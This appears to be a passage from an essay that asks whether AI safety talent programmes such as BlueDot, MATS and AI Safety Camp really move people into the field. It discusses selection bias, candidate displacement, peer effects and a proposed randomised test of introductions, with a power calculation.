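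ChatGPT also came out between the two counts, in November 2022, and some people with no career plan at the start of that year might have turned to AI safety even without a course. BlueDot could have estimated how many by looking up the 108 applicants who didn't get a place.

The study doesn't separate the effect of contacts from the effect of teaching. BlueDot offered all 342 people the same combination of readings and discussion groups, and it didn't report how many of the 105 found work through someone they had met. It now records attendance, but in 2022 it didn't know who attended each session, so it couldn't compare people who met their group every week with people who dropped out and read alone. That comparison would have been weak anyway, because keen people attend more.

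BlueDot Impact's current headline figure is harder to assess. It states on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but doesn't explain there how it calculated this. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for the basis of the figure and found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method.

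The figure probably doesn't mean that a quarter of all BlueDot's alumni found full-time work in AI safety. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so a quarter would be over 2,500 people, and BlueDot estimates that the whole field has a few thousand. The figure may include fellowships or biosecurity jobs, or cover only graduates who answered a survey. It can't come from the 2022 study, which measured a different outcome after a much longer time.

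Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other similar group.

### Where 647 fellows went

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers many more programmes. Clay chose nine fellowships that could lead straight to a job and went through 647 profiles of their fellows. MATS accounts for 218 of the profiles, and the other fellowships include GovAI, which does research on AI governance, and Talos, which places people in policy jobs.

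Clay quickly estimated, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of working in AI safety, that about 80% were still doing so. Clay found only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to an unrelated career have less reason to mention it. Some of the people found were still on a fellowship and had not had time to leave the field. Both the reliance on LinkedIn and the inclusion of current fellows probably make the 80% figure too high. MATS reports a similar figure of 75% for its alumni, but this is only a partial check because MATS fellows make up a third of Clay's data.

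Clay estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs but outside the teams explicitly working on safety. The commenter who had asked about this pointed out that even a full breakdown wouldn't show whether fellowships had moved people towards such jobs or away from them.

Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both. The table gives the figures for the five largest programmes.

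| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

A second fellowship could be a sign that the network is working, since a mentor on the first programme might tell a fellow about the second and recommend her for it. Clay found 13 links between GovAI and ERA, and another 13 between MATS and SPAR, which is not one of the nine programmes. But these numbers would look the same if people took a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, in a field of only a few thousand people. Clay had argued in *AI Safety's talent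 pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) that most programmes train researchers, although the field has a greater shortage of other kinds of people. One reader of the dataset suggested a more benign explanation, that some people need three months of paid, mentored time to change careers and others need six.

MATS fellows were the least likely of these five groups to do another fellowship afterwards. They may have had better contacts or a better-known name on their résumés, but MATS's extension also lets them get a second round of funding without joining another programme. A shortage of jobs doesn't explain every repeat, but it probably explains more of them than the network does, because most people would prefer a job to another temporary post. Contacts could still influence who gets the second fellowship. To find out, someone would have to ask the 72 whether they had been applying for jobs and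 how they heard about the next programme.

### Selection and other people's introductions

Programmes choose applicants who look likely to succeed, and people apply because they are already interested. A good career record may therefore reflect this selection more than the programme's effect. Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to allow for this when they assessed AI Safety Camp, which puts people into small research teams for a few weeks. Of the 101 participants they tracked, 21 had published on AI for the first time since the camp, not counting work that came out of it. They then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8.

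The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, so it is reassuring that Arb preferred the lower number. Those 8 people are 8% of those tracked, close to the 6% whom BlueDot thinks it redirected. But some of the 8 might also have entered the field without the camp, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters sees this as another sign of selection, arguing that people this motivated would probably have found their way into the field anyway. She may be right, but people would also work unpaid at a programme that was exceptionally useful to them, so the figure is consistent with either explanation.

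Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason they get hired. That is a fair objection to judging MATS only by how many people it redirected. But as she answered, speed can also be measured, by comparing how long fellows and similar applicants take to find a first role.

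Selection is also a problem within a cohort. The graduates with the most contacts may be the most sociable or the most determined, in which case they would have done better even without their contacts' help. Differences of this kind made the raw data in the LinkedIn experiment misleading.

Graduates also meet people elsewhere. Jesse Hoogland, the Timaeus founder who credited MATS with speeding up the organisation's research agenda, met his co-founder Stan van Wingerden at an effective altruism conference in London, according to van Wingerden. Hoogland then came to Amsterdam, where they worked in the same shared office and spent evenings discussing the organisation they might start. Van Wingerden gives that office much of the credit for their collaboration.

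Both accounts can be true, since the founders may have needed the conference, the office and MATS. Similarly, MATS presents Apollo Research as one of its main successes, while alumni of AI Safety Camp named it to Holton and Yagudin as a project with collaborators from the camp. A funder who added up the successes claimed by each programme would count the same organisation twice.

### Late benefits and displaced candidates

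Any benefit from contacts may take years to appear. Kidd says that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, typically take 6 to 18 months. A commenter with experience evaluating global health projects thought people might need to be followed for three to five years. BlueDot's six-month figure would miss help from a classmate who becomes a hiring manager in the fourth year. But by then, participants will also have met people through jobs and conferences, so it will be harder to tell which contacts mattered.

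Kidd is reluctant to wait for such results because he expects very advanced AI within a few years. But programs can already check on older cohorts. For example, BlueDot could look up its 2022 students again, about four years after they took its course.

An introduction can get someone a job without adding anyone to the field. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good candidates for one research post. Ana has taken a course, her facilitator introduces her to the hiring manager, and she gets the job. The programme can count this as a success, and Ana can truthfully say that the introduction got her the job. But without it, Ben would have been hired, and the field would have had just as many researchers.

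The introduction still helps the employer if Ana is better at the job than Ben, or if it saves months of searching. The field also gains someone if Ben takes another post that would have stayed empty. Displacement matters less when contacts help people found an organisation, because a new organisation can create jobs for others.

Career records include the person who was hired but not the person who would otherwise have got the job, so they can't show displacement. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else they were considering and what they would have done if that person hadn't applied. The closest example she found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the person it hired. A question like hers would take little time to ask, and hiring managers could also say whether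 an introduction had made any difference.

### Classmates who discourage each other

Researchers can study classmates without selection bias if they are grouped at random. Harvard Business School puts its students into sections of 80 to 95 that take all their first-year classes together. Lerner and Malmendier (2013), in *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends*, used these sections to test whether former entrepreneurs encourage their classmates to start companies.

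A computer program first placed about 200 students at random. It then took the rest in random order and assigned each to the section where that student would best even out characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and previous industry. It didn't balance the number of former entrepreneurs, so their share ranged from zero in some sections to 10% or more in others. Lerner and Malmendier collected records of 5,897 students who graduated between 1997 and 2004, and based their main analysis on the 60 sections with the most complete records.

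Students without experience as entrepreneurs were less likely to start a company after graduating if their section had more former entrepreneurs. An increase of 2.9 percentage points in the share of former entrepreneurs, which is two or three more people in a section, reduced the predicted share of other students starting companies from 3.9% to 2.9%. The whole decrease came from ventures that didn't succeed, and there was no detectable effect on successful ones.

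The authors couldn't observe conversations between students, but they think the most likely explanation is that former entrepreneurs helped classmates recognise bad ideas. Extra teaching doesn't explain the result, because students in sections with more former entrepreneurs didn't take more entrepreneurship classes. There was also no good evidence that the result depended on whether the former entrepreneurs had succeeded, as it might have if those with failed companies had simply put everyone off.

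The result for successful companies is also uncertain because there were only 19 of them. To count as a success, a company had to go public, sell for more than $5 million, or reach 50 employees or $5 million in annual revenue. A small firm would have counted as unsuccessful even if its founder was happy with it.

The study suggests that peers sometimes discourage each other, and that this can be useful. An AI safety graduate who has spent a year on short grants might persuade a classmate not to leave a secure job for work that doesn't suit her. The advice could also be wrong, and the field might lose someone it needed. Counting jobs can't distinguish good advice from bad here, because either way the career record would show one fewer person in the field.

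Harvard students differ in many ways from people entering AI safety. Every student in the study also had a section, so the results don't show the value of having classmates at all. But BlueDot could use the same method. It already uses software to form discussion groups based on when people are free. If it assigned people at random among the groups that fit their schedules, it could find out whether those grouped with experienced classmates later had different careers.

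### How to test introductions

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got into a programme with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar, because application scores are too imprecise to separate them reliably. If those just above the cutoff do much better later, the programme is probably the reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs many applicants near the cutoff, so she recommends combining data from several programmes. It can use past applications and public career records, so programmes don't have to change how they select participants.

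A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that the few best participants account for most of a programme's value, and that a comparison at the cutoff leaves them out. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

A bigger problem is that comparing applicants who just get into MATS with those who just miss can't isolate the value of contacts. Those who get in gain a mentor, a stipend, an office and a line on their résumés as well as a cohort, so even a large difference between the groups would only show that MATS as a whole had helped.

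To test whether contacts help careers, a programme would have to give everyone the same course and vary only the contacts. BlueDot Impact could offer introductions to a random half of the graduates who want to change careers. Each would get, say, three conversations with alumni who work in an area that interests them. The other half would still have their classmates and BlueDot's alumni directory, Slack and events. After 18 months, someone who didn't know who was in which group would check who was working full-time in AI safety. BlueDot should define what counts as an AI safety job before it sees any results. It should also compare everyone it offered introductions with everyone it didn't, because the people who take up the offer may be keener than those who ignore it.

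Suppose that 25% would find such work without the introductions and 35% with them. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 325.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if introductions make no difference, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists. BlueDot would need about 650 people in all, which seems feasible because it trains thousands of people a year, according to BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio*. If introductions raised the share only to 30%, perhaps because half the people ignored the offer, each group would need about 1,250 people.

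A single ARENA cohort is too small for this test. ARENA's eighth run had 26 graduates, or 13 per group, so the test would be likely to detect an effect only if introductions raised the share in work from 25% to roughly three-quarters. Reaching 650 people would take 25 runs of that size, or about ten years at ARENA's recent pace.

Some commenters on Thomas-Walters's audit also thought that randomising admission to a programme would be unfair to the strongest applicants. Kidd added that MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows. Randomising introductions instead avoids most of these problems, because nobody loses a place and alumni don't have time to meet everyone anyway.

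This test would not measure the effect of friendships within a cohort, because both groups would have them, and displacement could make its result misleading. If Ana were in the group with introductions and Ben in the group without, her job would raise one group's total and lower the other's. In the most extreme case, introductions would change only who found work, and 30% of the 650 people would find it either way. The test could then show 35% finding work in one group and 25% in the other, although the total would still be 195. BlueDot could check for displacement by offering introductions to a quarter of graduates in some rounds and three-quarters in others. If people without introductions did worse in the rounds where more of their classmates had them, some of the apparent benefit would come from classmates taking jobs they would otherwise have got.
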